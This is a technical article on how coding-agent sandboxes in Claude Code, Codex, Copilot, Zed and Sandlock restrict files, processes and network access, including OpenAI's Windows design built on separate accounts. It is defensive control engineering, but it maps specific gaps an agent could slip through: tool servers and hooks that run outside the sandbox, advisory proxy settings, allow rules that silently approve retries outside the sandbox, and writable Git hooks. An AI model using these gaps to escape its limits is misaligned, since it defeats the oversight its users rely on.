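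A mount needs an existing path to attach to, so files that don't exist yet are harder to protect. Codex blocks a missing protected path by mounting the null device, an always-empty file, over the first missing part of the path. Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder while the command runs and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays, and later attempts to save a setting at that path fail. On Linux, Codex searches for files that match a wildcard pattern such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts, down to a depth the user can set, so the rule can miss files that appear later.

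Seatbelt, the macOS mechanism, uses a text profile that permits or refuses kinds of operation on given paths. The kernel checks each operation against the profile, which can permit writing under `/repo` except in `/repo/.git`. The profile can also include patterns, which the kernel matches against a file's name at the moment of access. This is probably why wildcards work in all of Claude Code's path lists on macOS but in fewer places on Linux. OpenAI tests its Seatbelt profile by trying to write to Codex's settings and to a Git hook inside a writable project. The test passes only if both writes fail.

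All three mechanisms can produce puzzling errors. When Git updates a file during a merge, it removes the old copy and creates a new one. If the sandbox protects that file, the merge stops with "unable to unlink old". This looks like a Git fault, but it happens because removing a file requires a separate right, which the sandbox has denied.

### Claude Code's path lists and their order of precedence

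Claude Code has four lists of paths for sandboxed commands. `allowWrite` adds writable places, such as a build directory outside the project. `denyWrite` protects places inside an otherwise writable directory. `denyRead` blocks reading, and `allowRead` reopens part of what `denyRead` blocks. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, such as a denial of `Read(./.env)`. Claude Code copies these denials into the sandbox's lists, but it doesn't copy the sandbox's lists into the permission rules.

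Different kinds of conflict have different solutions:

| Conflict | What prevails |
|---|---|
| Permission rules that match the same tool call | Deny, then ask, then allow, however narrow each rule is |
| `denyRead` and `allowRead` | The narrower path |
| `denyWrite` inside a writable directory | `denyWrite` |
| One value in several settings files | The organisation's managed settings, then the command line, the user's own file for the project, the project's shared file, and the user's general file |
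| One list in several settings files | Neither, because Claude Code combines the lists |

The first two rows treat exceptions differently. Under the permission rules, as Anthropic explains, an allow rule can never make an exception to a deny rule. In the sandbox, `allowRead` exists to make exceptions. A user can deny the home directory, allow the project inside it, and deny one file inside the project, and all three entries take effect. The University of Vermont's guidance, last updated in August 2026, says however that `allowRead` overrides `denyRead`. If so, the denied file inside the project would be readable, so the difference is worth checking on one's own machine.

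The last row matters most when several people write settings. Claude Code combines the lists from their files, so each file can add entries but can't remove another file's. Both denials and permissions therefore stay in the combined lists. If a company blocks the home directory, a developer can reopen parts of it with `allowRead`, unless the company sets `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore every `allowRead` entry except the company's own.

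Paths in Claude Code's settings are also easy to get wrong. In the sandbox lists, `/tmp/build` is an absolute path. In a permission rule, a single leading slash starts from a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule, and an absolute path needs two slashes. A dot means the project's top directory in the project's settings but `~/.claude` in the user's general settings. A policy that denies access to the home directory but allows reading the project will block the whole project too if someone copies it into the wrong settings file. People who want only that policy can use `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which doesn't require them to write paths.

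### Why parts of the workspace stay read-only

A Git hook is a script in `.git/hooks` that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as before a commit. If the agent writes a hook and alice later commits from her own terminal, the hook runs with all her rights and none of the agent's restrictions. Shell startup files such as `.bashrc` carry the same risk when the shell loads them. The agent's own settings are a more direct problem, since a command that can edit them can give the agent more access the next time it runs.

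Claude Code therefore refuses writes to certain paths even inside directories where commands can otherwise write:

- its own settings, skills and hooks, in the working directory and in every directory above it
- shell startup files, Git settings, editor settings, and the hooks and config inside `.git`, in the working directory
- top-level files that would make Git treat the working directory itself as a repository's internal storage
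- most of the user's `~/.claude` folder

No `allowWrite` entry lifts this protection. Only switching off file isolation entirely removes it, and Anthropic doesn't let a project's own settings do that, so a newly downloaded repository cannot turn the protection off.

Codex keeps all of `.git` and its own settings folder, `.codex`, read-only. Vaughan wrote in April 2026 that these protections apply regardless of the user's policy, but according to OpenAI's current documentation, a user can explicitly override the protection of `.codex`. A custom profile should extend the built-in workspace profile, because one written from scratch may lack these safeguards.

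Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, so `git commit` fails and, as OpenAI notes, Codex has to ask for permission. Claude Code blocks writes only to the hooks and the config, so its agent can commit freely, but it can also damage the project's history, which is often the only backup of the source. Codex's choice is safer when the repository has no second copy, but the extra prompts add less protection when every commit goes to a server within minutes.

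Neither list covers everything that runs later. A Makefile or a package.json can start programs whenever somebody builds the project, and an agent often has good reason to edit them. OpenAI therefore advises treating writes to build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive. Zhao's system lets the agent work on a copy of the project and specially checks changes to such files when they are copied back to the original. That check doesn't cover ordinary source code. If alice runs the edited program outside any sandbox, the agent's changes run with her rights. File rules can't prevent this without stopping the agent from doing its job, so somebody has to read the changes, or alice has to run the program under the same limits as the agent.

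### A worked example

Suppose alice keeps a project in `~/ledger`. It contains source code, build output, a Git repository, a `.env` file of passwords and service keys, and `shared`, a library that two other projects also use. In the table, execute covers both passing through a directory and running the programs in it.

| Path | Read | Write | Execute | Create | Delete | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
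| `src/` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | This is the work itself, and Git can restore committed files |
| `build/` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | The compiler replaces these files constantly, and alice can rebuild them |
| `.git/` | yes | no | yes | no | no | Hooks run later with alice's rights, and the history is her backup |
| `.env` | no | no | no | no | no | The tests can use dummy keys |
| `shared/` | yes | no | yes | no | no | A change would reach the other two projects |

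For Claude Code, alice would put this in the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)", "Edit(./.git/**)", "Edit(./shared/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env"],
      "allowRead": ["."],
      "denyWrite": ["./.git", "./.env", "./shared"]
    }
  }
}
```

The secrets file appears in both sandbox denial lists because blocking reads alone doesn't prevent a file from being overwritten or deleted. In Codex, `deny` blocks both reading and writing. The permission rules at the top apply to Claude's own file tools, which run outside the sandbox. If alice's compiler is in her home directory, she will also have to restore read access to its path, and may need several attempts to find everything it reads.

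With a separate account, alice could get nearly the same table from permissions alone. She would give alice-agent read, write and execute rights on `src`, `build` and everything already in them. It would get only read and execute on `.git`, `shared` and `ledger` itself, and no rights on `.env`. People tend to get the `ledger` entry wrong. If alice-agent could write there, it could delete `.env` without being able to read it, or rename `.git` and put another folder in its place. Without write permission on `ledger`, it can't add a README at the top of the project, so alice has to create one for it.

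The account also needs execute permission on alice's home directory. This would let it open any file there that everyone can read and whose name it can guess, so alice would do better to move the project somewhere like `/srv/ledger` first.

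## Making the limits cover every process the agent starts

Alice asks her agent to run the tests in `~/ledger`, and the agent sends one command, `npm test`. That command starts npm, a package manager for JavaScript, which looks up the project's test command and starts make, a build tool. Make finds that a library is missing and runs npm to install it. The library's package includes a setup script, so npm starts Node, a JavaScript interpreter, to run the script before the tests begin.

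```
harness
└─ npm test
   └─ make
      ├─ npm install
      │  └─ node setup.js
      └─ python run_tests.py
```

The harness handled only the top line. Neither alice nor the model requested `setup.js`, which was downloaded from the internet just before it ran.

### What passes down the process tree

On Linux, a process usually starts another program with two system calls, `fork`, which copies the process, and `execve`, which replaces the program running in the copy. Both calls normally preserve Landlock rules and the arrangement of mounts, as they do user and group IDs. If the agent's sandbox forbids writing to `shared/`, `setup.js` can't write there either, even though no rule names the script. A child can add restrictions but can't lift the ones it inherited. The restrictions last as long as the process runs, so they still apply to a program that continues in the background after npm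 exits.

Tying network limits to an account can also extend them to the processes an agent starts. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, runs each agent as a dedicated user and applies a firewall rule to that user. The rule rejects all traffic that doesn't go through the test's proxy, including traffic from child processes.

Processes can also inherit secrets. Each process normally gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, where developers often keep service keys, so `setup.js` could get alice's GitHub token without opening a file. Claude Code can remove the variables she names before each sandboxed command. It can also replace their values with placeholders, which a proxy outside the sandbox swaps for the real ones in requests to approved hosts. Copilot's command-line agent does this by default for Git and GitHub credentials, but alice has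 to list any other variables herself.

Inherited limits cause trouble when a program the agent starts needs more access than the agent should have. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers research code that the compiler has to read but the agent must not. A rule about a path can't specify which program is reading, and a build started by the agent inherits the agent's permissions. One recent system can check whether a process descends from a particular program, but the compiler still inherits the agent's label. Alice could have something outside the agent's process tree run the build and return the result, though the agent would still learn whatever the build printed.

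Inherited limits also apply only to processes descended from the agent. The `docker` command passes most of its work to a background service that was already running. That service acts with its own rights, which makes it a possible confused deputy. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command use Docker's socket, the channel to that service, effectively gives the command access to the host system. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional filter to block such sockets, and its `/sandbox` panel shows whether the filter is missing.

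### Why a check on the command's text covers only the command

Claude Code's permission rules match the text of a command. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts before checking it, so if alice allows `npm test *`, her approval doesn't extend to a second command after `&&`. It also strips certain wrappers, so the rule still matches `timeout 30 npm test`. A deny rule applies even to a command nested inside a loop.

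The text `npm test` doesn't contain make or `setup.js`, so even careful matching won't find them there. The same program can also start in a form the rule's author didn't foresee. Anthropic therefore says a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". *Manage approvals and permissions*, a documentation page for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, gives a similar warning about automatic approval of terminal commands. The editor parses zsh and fish commands as if they were written for bash, so it can miss differences in syntax.

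The harm from a missed match depends on what the rule is for. When a deny rule misses, the command may run. Claude Code also uses text matching to decide which commands may run outside the sandbox, and there a command that doesn't match stays inside. If alice lists `docker compose *` as an exception, a make target that calls Docker doesn't match, so the build may fail but gains no extra access. Exceptions still need care, because everything a matching command starts also runs outside the sandbox. If the command acts on a file the agent can edit, the agent can influence what runs with alice's full rights.

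Text rules can make distinctions that the kernel can't. The kernel treats `git push` as a program connecting to a permitted host, so only a rule about the command can require alice's approval before her colleagues receive unfinished work.

| | Permission rules in the harness | Limits in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| What they check | The tool and its arguments, before the action starts | System calls, while each process runs |
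| What they miss | Whatever the command starts later | Which tool the model called, and why |
| What they cover | The tools the model calls, including those that start no process | Processes started under the limits, and their descendants |
| How refusal looks to the agent | A refusal from the harness, sometimes with the user's reason, or a tool that is missing altogether | An ordinary error, such as "Operation not permitted" |

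If alice refuses an action and types a comment, Claude receives the comment as the reason and continues working. A refusal from the kernel is harder to interpret. The kernel returns an error code to Node, which prints a message, and npm may add its own. In *Permission Denied*, the agents get only errors such as "read-only file system" or a 403 response from the proxy, which could also come from a misconfigured machine. An agent may then waste several steps trying to repair something that isn't broken. To help with this, Claude Code adds the name of a blocked host to the command's result.

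Claude may also ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, Alice normally gets a prompt for this, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. If she saved a rule for `npm test *` to avoid repeated prompts, a blocked test run, including `setup.js`, can restart with all her rights without asking her. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. Copilot's command-line agent has a similar setting, which is worth turning off if the environment contains secrets because, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, an approved retry gets the real values instead of placeholders.

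### Coverage gaps in Claude Code, Copilot and Zed

Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands Claude runs and their children. Claude's built-in web tools, like its file tools, follow the permission rules instead. Three other kinds of program run outside it with alice's full access:

- local tool servers, which give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP)
- command hooks, which Claude Code runs automatically at certain points in a session
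- language servers, which analyse source code

The sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless `failIfUnavailable` is true.

To limit every process the agent starts, alice has to start Claude Code itself inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine, so that its tools, servers and hooks inherit the limits. Anthropic offers a sandbox runtime for this, which is still a research preview. Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended runs.

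A boundary around the whole program has to allow whatever the program needs, including its connection to the model and write access to its settings folder. Within that folder, alice should still deny writes to the files that define hooks, permissions and tool servers. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected paths only once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover the Git hooks of a repository that the agent downloads later.

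In June, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a Copilot sandbox that restricted shell commands. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, the command-line agent now also runs tool servers and language servers in the sandbox by default. But Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* states that Copilot's built-in file tools stay outside the process sandbox and use the editor's own permission checks.

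GitHub is less explicit about the command-line agent. It says "most" commands and tools run inside an operating-system sandbox, and it describes web requests as operations within the application. A release note, *npm @github/copilot 1.0.69-3*, describes a change that lets built-in file edits bypass the sandbox if the user approves, which implies that these edits otherwise follow the sandbox's policy. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a summary on a personal website, lists shell commands, built-in searches and local servers as sandboxed processes, but not file edits. The application therefore probably checks file edits itself.

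| What runs | Claude Code | Copilot's command-line agent | Zed's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their children | In the sandbox | In the sandbox | In the sandbox |
| Built-in file tools | Permission rules | Probably the application's own check | Tool permissions |
| Built-in web requests | Permission rules | The application applies the sandbox's network policy | The sandbox limits the hosts |
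| Language servers | Full access | In the sandbox by default | Outside the sandbox |

The table assumes that the user has turned on each sandbox. Zed, another code editor, sandboxes only its own agent's terminal and fetch tools, not extensions or other companies' agents running in the editor.

The gap for file tools matters less than the one for servers and hooks. A file tool reads or changes a path the harness already knows and starts no other programs, so a check in the application can work well, though no kernel limit backs it up if it has a bug. A tool server is an ordinary program that can start anything alice can. People who install tool servers from strangers therefore have a good reason to run all of Claude Code inside a boundary.

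### System-call filters, resource caps and the execute bit

Landlock and mounts control access to files, but a process can request many other operations from the kernel through system calls. Seccomp, another Linux feature, filters system calls. A process installs a short filter, and the kernel runs it on every later call from that process and its descendants. The filter can allow a call, refuse it with an error, end the process or pass the call to another program for a decision. A typical filter refuses calls that a build never needs, such as loading a kernel module.

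A seccomp filter receives only the number of the system call and its raw arguments. When a program opens a file, it passes the address in memory where the path is stored, and the filter can't read what is there. So seccomp can block all calls of one type, but it can't by itself allow access to `/repo` and refuse access to `/home`.

A build can also cause trouble with legitimate calls, for example by starting processes until the machine stops responding. Linux's traditional limits don't work well for a process tree. Each child process inherits the full memory limit, so eight compilers limited to 2 GB each can use 16 GB between them. The limit on the number of processes counts everything that runs under the same user ID, so if the build runs under alice's own account, the count includes her browser. Control groups (cgroups) solve both problems by counting a process and its descendants together,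 though setting them up may require an administrator.

The system calls also show why an interpreter can run a script that has no execute bit. If alice removes the bit from `clean.py` and the agent runs `./clean.py`, the `execve` call names that file, and the kernel refuses. If the agent runs `python clean.py`, the call names Python, which only needs to read the script. Blocking Python would also stop the tests, and if alice blocks reading the script, the agent can write another script that does the same thing. Limits on which files and hosts a process can reach apply whichever program is running.

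### Sandlock's fixed rules and its supervisor

Wang and Zheng combine these mechanisms in Sandlock, which divides the rules by when they can be decided. A process's permission to write under `/repo` doesn't change while it runs, so Sandlock gives that rule to Landlock before the program starts. Permission to connect depends on the address, which is known only when the process makes the call, so Sandlock leaves that decision to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. If neither Landlock nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the action.

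To start a command, Sandlock forks a child, which applies the Landlock rules and a seccomp filter and then waits. The command's own code begins only after the supervisor is ready. Suppose alice's policy allows connections to the package registry alone, and `npm install` tries to connect:

1. npm makes a `connect` call, with the destination address stored in its memory.
2. The seccomp filter sends the call to the supervisor, and npm waits.
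3. The supervisor copies the address and compares it with a list of permitted addresses, which Sandlock looked up when the sandbox started.
4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor duplicates npm's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address. Otherwise it returns an error.
5. npm continues with the result.

The kernel never rereads the address from npm's memory, so nothing can change it between the check and the connection. If the policy restricts only TCP port numbers, Landlock enforces it, and no call has to wait for the supervisor.

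The supervisor, the program that started the sandbox, can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests may not, so the supervisor can cut off the network when it detects the test runner starting. Wang and Zheng treat a program's name as a signal, not a security boundary, because hostile code can use any name. `setup.js` runs during installation, before the network is cut off, but it can still connect only to permitted addresses.

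For tasks that mix private data with untrusted text, Sandlock can connect separately restricted commands with a pipe. One command might read a private file and pass the text to another that can't open the file. As with the separate roles Microsoft recommends, this limits what each command can reach but doesn't check the data passed through the pipe.

The supervisor also enforces resource caps without cgroups. It counts new processes and returns an error when a program tries to exceed the limit. For memory, it adds up the address space that programs request and ends a process that goes over the cap. Programs often reserve more memory than they use, so this cap has to be set high. Wang and Zheng consider these caps sufficient for buggy code, but regard cgroups as stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

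The Sandlock measurements come from a workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Redis, which appears in the table, is a fast database that keeps its data in memory.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `echo` once | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 260 ms |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the figure without a sandbox |
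| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of the figure without a sandbox |
| Small network exchange, with Sandlock's supervisor handling each message | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

For a task with 30 commands, Sandlock would add about 0.15 seconds, while starting a new Docker container for each command would add nearly 8 seconds. Keeping one container open for the whole task would avoid most of that delay. The extra 0.035 ms per network message hardly matters when a call to a language model takes at least 100 ms.

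The Redis result is weaker evidence about builds, which constantly start processes and open files. Redis is a single long-running server, and the test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so few calls had to wait for the supervisor. In a separate test, Sandlock created 1,000 restricted copies of a process in about 530 ms, so a build with 2,000 processes might spend about a second creating them. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until someone accepts or discards them. By default this sends file operations through the supervisor, and the benchmarks don't measure how much time this adds.

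Python, make, Node and the test runner pytest worked unmodified under Sandlock once they had access to their temporary directories. Sandlock also gave the right result in ten checks of what it should allow or refuse, including a limit of four processes and a memory cap of 64 MB. Ten cases chosen in advance can show that the rules are in force, but they show little about how well the sandbox would resist a determined attacker. Sandlock shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. For hostile code from several customers on one computer, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

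## A worked example: separate accounts for OpenAI's Codex on Windows

Landlock and bubblewrap exist only on Linux and Seatbelt only on macOS, so an agent on Windows needs something else. When David Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox. Users either approved nearly every command, even those that only read files, or turned on Full Access mode, which removed all restrictions. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains how the team built a sandbox from older Windows mechanisms and why it ended up with two extra user accounts. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the article to 13 May 2026. OpenAI had also published the sandbox's code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads*, so outsiders can compare the article with the code.

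### Why OpenAI rejected AppContainer, Windows Sandbox and integrity levels

AppContainer is a sandbox built into Windows, which enforces its limits. It suits an app whose developer knows in advance exactly what the app needs to access. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other programs the model picks, so nobody can list in advance everything it will need. Wiesen objected to the narrow range of programs AppContainer fits, not to its strength.

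Windows Sandbox is a small virtual machine with a fresh desktop, and everything in it disappears when the session ends. It isolates programs better than AppContainer and runs ordinary software. But alice wants her agent to work on her real `ledger` project with the compiler she has already installed. She would have to set up her tools again in the virtual machine and connect the project to it. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox, which ruled it out for a product meant for everyone.

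Mandatory Integrity Control looked more promising. Windows gives processes and files an integrity level, such as low, medium or high, and a process can't write to anything above its own level, even if the access control list would allow it. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level, marked the workspace as low and left the rest of the disk at medium. Windows would then have blocked writes everywhere else, and alice wouldn't have needed administrator rights to set it up.

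The mark on the workspace would have let low-integrity processes, the least trusted programs on Windows, write to Alice's source code whether or not Codex had started them. OpenAI needed a way to give write access only to Codex's commands.

### An invented SID and a second check on writing

A Windows access control list can name a SID that belongs to no user or group. OpenAI's first prototype relied on such an invented, or synthetic, SID called `sandbox-write`. It worked in four steps:

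1. Codex created the SID.
2. It gave the SID permission to write, execute and delete in the workspace and in any other writable folders listed in the user's settings.
3. It denied the SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the workspace.
4. It started each command with a write-restricted token, an access token that makes Windows check every write twice.

The second check uses a separate list of SIDs stored in the token. If U is the account that the command runs under and R is the restricted list, then:

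write succeeds ⇔ U may write ∧ at least one SID in R may write

In the prototype, U was alice and R was {Everyone, alice's sign-in session, `sandbox-write`}. The table applies the rule to four files, assuming the project is in `C:\Users\alice\ledger`.

| File | May alice write? | May a SID in R write? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ledger\src\main.py` | yes | yes, `sandbox-write` | succeeds |
| `ledger\.git\config` | yes | no, because of the denial | fails |
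| `Documents\taxes.xlsx` | yes | no, because no entry allows it | fails |
| a file in `ledger` that alice may only read | no | yes, `sandbox-write` | fails |

The intersection rule applies here too, so both alice's rights and the sandbox's grant must allow an action. `.git` needs its own denial because the workspace's permission would otherwise apply to it as well. Only Codex's tokens contain the invented SID, so the new entries don't open alice's files to other programs, whereas an integrity label would.

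Two weaknesses appeared in practice. Access entries stay on the disk after a session ends, so when all workspaces shared one SID, an agent working on one project could also write to other projects where Codex had run before. OpenAI gave each workspace its own SID in February 2026. The other weakness is that Everyone is on the restricted list, so both checks can succeed in a folder outside the workspace if it lets Everyone write. OpenAI began adding denials to such folders in November 2025, but its documentation page *Windows* still describes a warning about folders the sandbox can't fully protect for this reason. If the warning appears, it is worth removing Everyone's write access from the folders it lists, provided nothing else depends on that access.

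The second check applies only to writing, so the prototype's commands could read whatever alice could. This matched OpenAI's default policy but left no way to enforce a narrower one.

### Why the network limits were only advisory

Since the commands could read so much data, OpenAI also had to stop them from sending it anywhere. Windows Firewall could block this, but adding a rule generally requires administrator rights, and OpenAI wanted a sandbox that worked without them.

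The prototype changed the commands' environment instead. Many developer tools read a proxy's address from variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, so Codex set these to an address on alice's own machine where nothing answered. It also made Git's SSH connections fail immediately and put stand-in scripts ahead of the real `ssh` and `scp` programs. If the agent ran `npm install`, the download would normally fail and would need alice's approval to go ahead.

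None of this involved the kernel, so it worked only for programs that consult those settings. Many harmless programs don't, because they have their own networking code. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and says OpenAI didn't design it to withstand hostile code. This was a serious gap for a sandbox with such broad read access, and it was why OpenAI built a second version.

A firewall rule had to block the agent's commands and everything they started without affecting alice's other programs. OpenAI considered what such a rule could match:

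| What the rule matches | Why it doesn't work |
|---|---|
| The invented SID | Windows Firewall can't match a SID on a token's restricted list |
| `codex.exe` | The rule misses Git, Python and everything else that Codex starts |
| `python.exe` | The rule also blocks Python when alice runs it herself |
| Alice's account | The rule also blocks her browser |
| A port, such as 443 | The rule blocks that port for her other programs too, and leaves other ports open |

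The account was the most useful of these because child processes inherit it. It failed only because the commands and alice shared the same account. If the commands had their own account, a rule for that account would cover them and their child processes and no others, as in the Linux tests in *Permission Denied*. OpenAI therefore chose separate accounts and accepted that setup would need administrator rights.

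### Setting up two local users

The redesigned sandbox, which OpenAI calls elevated, creates two local users, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A Windows Firewall rule blocks all outbound connections from the offline account and doesn't apply to the online one. Vaughan explains that Codex runs a command under the offline account when the command shouldn't have network access. Because the rule blocks every connection from that account, Codex needs another mechanism, such as a proxy, to let a command reach only certain hosts.

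A separate program does the setup, so that `codex.exe` itself never has to run as administrator. After alice approves the Windows prompt, the setup program:

1. creates the invented SID and the two users, if they don't exist yet
2. encrypts the users' credentials and stores them in a place that neither of them can read
3. creates the firewall rules, or checks that the existing ones are correct
4. gives the two users read access to folders they need

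Codex has to keep the credentials because it runs as alice and must sign in as a sandbox user to start a command. The encryption is tied to the machine, according to Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox*. A stolen copy of the file is therefore useless on another computer, but on alice's computer the folder's permissions have to keep the sandbox users out. OpenAI asks people to leave this folder out when they send diagnostic files.

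The prototype's commands could read alice's files because they ran as alice. Commands run from a separate account normally can't, because Windows doesn't let one user read another's profile folder by default, and alice keeps `ledger` in hers. Wiesen says setup adds read access, where it's missing, to alice's profile, the Windows folder, both Program Files folders and ProgramData. Changing permissions on so many files can take a long time, so this step continues in the background after alice starts work. The list is deliberately incomplete. If a command can't read a folder it needs, alice can add that folder for the current session with `/sandbox-add-read-dir`.

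The two checks on writing remain, but U in the formula is now CodexSandboxOffline or CodexSandboxOnline. Setup therefore has to give both the sandbox users and the invented SID write access to the workspace. Unlike the prototype, this version doesn't limit the agent to alice's own rights, because the agent runs under a separate account.

### The command runner

OpenAI first planned for `codex.exe` to sign in as the sandbox user, create a restricted token for that user and use the token to start the command. The first two steps worked, but the third did not work reliably because a process running as alice lacked the privilege to start another process with that token.

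OpenAI's solution was a small extra program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, that runs on the sandbox user's side. When the agent wants to run `npm test`:

1. `codex.exe`, running as alice, signs in as CodexSandboxOffline and starts the runner under that account, with an ordinary token.
2. The runner opens its own token and finds the SID of the current sign-in session.
3. It creates a write-restricted token whose list contains Everyone, that session and the invented SID.
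4. It starts `npm test` with the restricted token.

Everything that `npm test` starts inherits the account and the restrictions. The runner has no write restriction, so its executable file needs protection. OpenAI later placed a copy in a folder where the sandbox users can run it but can't modify it.

The finished design has four layers: `codex.exe`, the setup program, the runner and the command. Wiesen admits that it's complicated, but each part has a purpose. The restricted token limits writing, the extra account makes the firewall rule possible, and the setup program and runner are needed because of the extra account.

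### What the permission changes broke

Wiesen lists three drawbacks of the prototype besides its weak network limits. Setting permissions can be slow in some workspaces, the permissions are real changes to the user's disk, and changing the policy may mean adjusting them all again. On macOS, by contrast, Codex only has to generate a different Seatbelt profile. Vaughan treats the slow setup and the difficulty of changing policy as reasons for abandoning the prototype. Wiesen's explanation is more convincing, because any sandbox of this kind has these drawbacks, including the redesign.

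The redesign made more intrusive changes to the disk than the prototype did. Wiesen considers the prototype's entries fairly harmless because they name a SID that only the sandbox uses. But the redesign also adds entries for two real users, and other programs can react to those. OpenSSH, for example, won't use a private key that other users can read. Once setup had given the sandbox users read access to alice's `.ssh` folder, her own SSH connections could stop working, even when Codex wasn't running.

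A GitHub issue from February 2026, described by Gadget Hacks, collected several complaints of this kind:

- The sandbox users had read access to all of `C:\Users`, and on some machines to entire secondary drives.
- SSH stopped working.
- One user traced copy-protection errors in the Vivaldi browser and blocked child processes in the craft program Cricut Design Space to the new entries. Reinstalling the programs didn't help, but removing the entries by hand did.
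- The entries remained after people had uninstalled Codex.

The first complaint goes beyond what Wiesen describes, because `C:\Users` contains everybody's profile. On a shared computer, alice's agent might have been able to read files that alice herself could not. Both accounts already appear in the issue, so the complaints are about this design and not the prototype, although Gadget Hacks presents the two accounts as part of a later remedy.

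OpenAI replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon, and that people who objected could switch to the unelevated sandbox, which keeps the prototype's approach. That mode doesn't add read entries for the extra users, so it should prevent the SSH fault. But it doesn't reduce how much the agent can read, because commands run as alice and can read everything she can. The network limits also become advisory again.

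OpenAI fixed the SSH fault on 26 February 2026 with a change titled *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*. Setup now gives the sandbox users access to each item in alice's profile separately and skips ten folders, including `.ssh`, `.aws`, `.azure`, `.kube` and `.docker`. This also keeps many cloud credentials away from the agent, although OpenAI said it made the change because of the OpenSSH problem. If setup can't list the profile's contents, however, it gives the sandbox users access to the whole profile folder.

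A fixed list of names would miss SSH keys stored in a folder called `.keys`, so OpenAI added a small scanner in April. As described in *windows sandbox rs*, the directory that holds the sandbox's code, the scanner reads alice's SSH settings, finds the files they refer to and excludes the folders in her profile that contain them. A companion change stopped Codex from adding entries to the profile folder itself. Gadget Hacks missed both changes when it reported in May that nobody had confirmed any narrowing of read access. Wiesen's article, also from May, still lists the profile folder, so the code is the more reliable source here.

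Gadget Hacks could not confirm that uninstalling Codex removes the permission entries, and no fix appears to have followed. The February change affects only what setup adds, so entries from older versions may still be on people's disks. Anyone who installed Codex on Windows before May 2026 can look for the two sandbox users in the permissions of their profile folder and secondary drives.

Users have reported other faults since. In April, one found that a directory had ended up belonging to CodexSandboxOffline, and writes to it failed until an administrator repaired the permissions. In August, a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop for Windows*, described a setup program that could no longer start from the Microsoft Store version of Codex, which stopped every sandboxed command from running. The user got the commands working again with a different copy of the program, but a separate permission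 problem remained. These are single reports, so they don't show how common the faults are.

### Choosing between the elevated and unelevated versions

| | Unelevated | Elevated |
|---|---|---|
| Account that runs the commands | Alice's | One of the two sandbox users |
| Administrator rights | Not needed | Needed for setup |
| Writing outside the workspace | Blocked by the second check | Blocked by the second check |
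| Network | Settings that some programs ignore | Firewall rule on the offline user |
| Reading | Everything alice can read | Whatever setup or Windows has opened to the sandbox users |
| Changes to permissions on the disk | Entries for the invented SID | The same, plus entries for the sandbox users |

OpenAI recommends the elevated version whenever it works, and the firewall rule alone justifies that recommendation. The main reason to use the other version is that a company laptop's policy forbids new local users or firewall changes. Even after setup succeeds, commands sometimes fail with error 1385, which means Windows policy blocks the sandbox users from signing in the way Codex needs. An administrator can grant them the right to sign in that way.

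If setup fails, Codex may switch to the unelevated version. This version still protects Alice's files outside the workspace from changes, so she might not notice the switch, but its network protection is much weaker. People who rely on the firewall rule should check which version is running after installing Codex, and again after any change to the machine's policies. Codex can also run inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, where it uses its Linux sandbox.

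Control over reading remains the weakest part of the design. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) describes broad read access as still the default and acknowledges the risk to stored service keys. Alice can narrow that access with a permission profile that denies, for example, every file matching `**/*.env`, as OpenAI's documentation shows.

The separate accounts also help restrict reading, although OpenAI added them for the firewall. A sandbox user can read only what someone has given it access to, so setup can grant access to fewer folders. When OpenAI added restricted reading to the elevated version, it made the unelevated version reject policies that restrict reading, because the second access check there doesn't cover reads.

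### Microsoft's containers as a third option

OpenAI is now adding a sandbox that Microsoft maintains, called Microsoft Execution Containers. *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (Help Net Security, July 2026) named OpenAI among the companies working with the containers, then in preview, and quoted Wiesen on combining them with Codex. By their general release in October, Clubic listed Codex among the supported tools.

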